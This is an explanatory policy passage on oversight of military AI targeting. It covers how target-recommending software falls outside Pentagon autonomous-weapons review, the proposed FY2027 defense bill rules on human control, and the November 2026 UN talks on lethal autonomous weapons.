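A program could combine most of them. While the link works, the pilot could get at least five seconds to look at a picture of the target. If the link fails, the jet could shoot down missiles but not choose new fighters to attack. A commander who needed the jet to do more could grant it extra authority for a few minutes over a named area, with a signature in the record. People would still disagree about when to grant that authority. Tests can measure how often the jet would choose the wrong target under jamming, but people have to decide how many such mistakes to accept to protect the tanker.

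### Is targeting software a weapon?

A program can avoid some of these limits by moving the choice of target out of the weapon. Suppose software on the ground picks an enemy fighter as a target and sends that choice to the pilot, who accepts after two seconds. The pilot has selected the target, so the jet counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The directive probably doesn't cover the software, because it isn't a weapon.

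DiNapoli gives a real example from Project Convergence, a 2020 demonstration of new military technology. A ground station called TITAN gathered data from many sources. Software called Prometheus recognized threats in the data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM, another program, matched each target with a weapon. Together they did almost everything except fire. But Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 does not govern them.

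The department's ethical principles for AI and its 2024 test manual apply to systems that recommend targets, even those that aren't part of a weapon. DiNapoli's conclusion that no public rules cover such systems outside weapons is therefore a little too strong. But the principles and the manual don't settle how much a person must know before accepting a recommended target. The department may also skip the legal review that it gives new weapons, because it does not believe that international law requires one for new methods of warfare.

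These systems can change human decisions without replacing them. Israel's military has used a system called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza. DiNapoli writes that the military used to run out of good targets, but with AI it could assemble new ones faster than it attacked them. The time available to check targets then becomes the constraint. If ten analysts each work ten hours a day and spend 30 minutes on each target, they can check 200 targets a day. If the software proposes 1,000 a day, they have six minutes for each.

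The Pentagon is building more software of this kind. On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents for commanders that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Whether it does will depend on how many decisions people have to make and how much time they have for each.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies proposes counting the whole chain of targeting software as part of the weapon. This would stop programs from escaping review by moving a model from the jet to a ground station. But one targeting program may serve 20 kinds of weapon, and if every important update needed approval from three senior officials, the military might leave known faults in place for months. Someone would also have to decide where the chain begins, since even a weather forecast can affect a strike.

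Tan prefers to update the current definitions. That would be less disruptive, because programs already use them to classify their weapons, and the same terms can still describe older systems. But an update would close the gap only if it addressed software that recommends targets. Redefining autonomous weapons would not help if the directive still excluded systems that are not weapons.

DiNapoli wants one standard for AI that develops, selects or engages targets, whether or not it is inside a weapon, which would avoid the argument over definitions. The department could apply this standard without sending every program to senior officials. Software that proposes a specific target could face the same tests of error rates and displays as the jet's own model, while the three officials continued to review only weapons that can attack by themselves. The standard would cover the system on the ground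 but not the weather forecast.

### The 2027 defense bill

Congress had not passed a final defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 by mid-November 2026, so its proposals on autonomous weapons were not yet law. The most detailed come from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which approved its bill 18 to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

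The committee would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association reports that it would also require systems to have:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or end an action;
- a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- enough data for the people in control to monitor the system;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

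These rules are firmer than the 2023 directive, which does not require that anyone be able to take manual control. But the pilot can't steer the escort jet by hand while an enemy is jamming its link, so the jet could not comply if Congress means that manual control must always be possible. If Congress means only that the jet must have the equipment for manual control, the jet could comply even though the pilot couldn't steer it during jamming. The same question arises for a missile without a receiver, if the rules apply to it.

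The Senate text would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The Senate text would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that covered systems work against enemies who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

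The committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy, and its bill would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems similar to Hegseth's. According to the National Law Review, that command would have authority over operational testing. It would therefore help evaluate the weapons it wants to field, which makes an independent test office more important.

The Senate committee based its rules on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted them into its draft. This gives them a better chance of becoming law than a bill with support from only one party. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a program in that bill to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House committee's earlier version also included a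 framework for deploying AI models quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Neither article mentions rules on human control like the Senate's. Since both chambers want to record AI failures, that idea may be the easiest to keep in a compromise.

The Senate failed to begin debate on the bill on 14 July, for reasons that had little to do with autonomous weapons. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action against Iran and the size of the budget. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the year's defense spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

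Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain. If the bill fails, the next Congress could write stricter rules on autonomy, but President Trump could veto them.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

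At the latest conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

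About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and a proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to negotiate a treaty failed. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections about procedure had already led to the cancellation of several formal meetings.

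Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

Under the ICRC's proposal, countries would have to decide whether the escort jet directly targets people, because it attacks aircraft but an enemy fighter usually has a pilot inside. They would also have to agree on how predictable the jet's model must be. The November decision imposes no new limits on the jet, and the Air Force could field such an aircraft before the experts finish in 2028. The existing law of war applies in the meantime.

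Some observers and former military officers think countries should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). They could draw support from the 163 states that backed an October UN resolution calling for negotiations. A separate treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined it.
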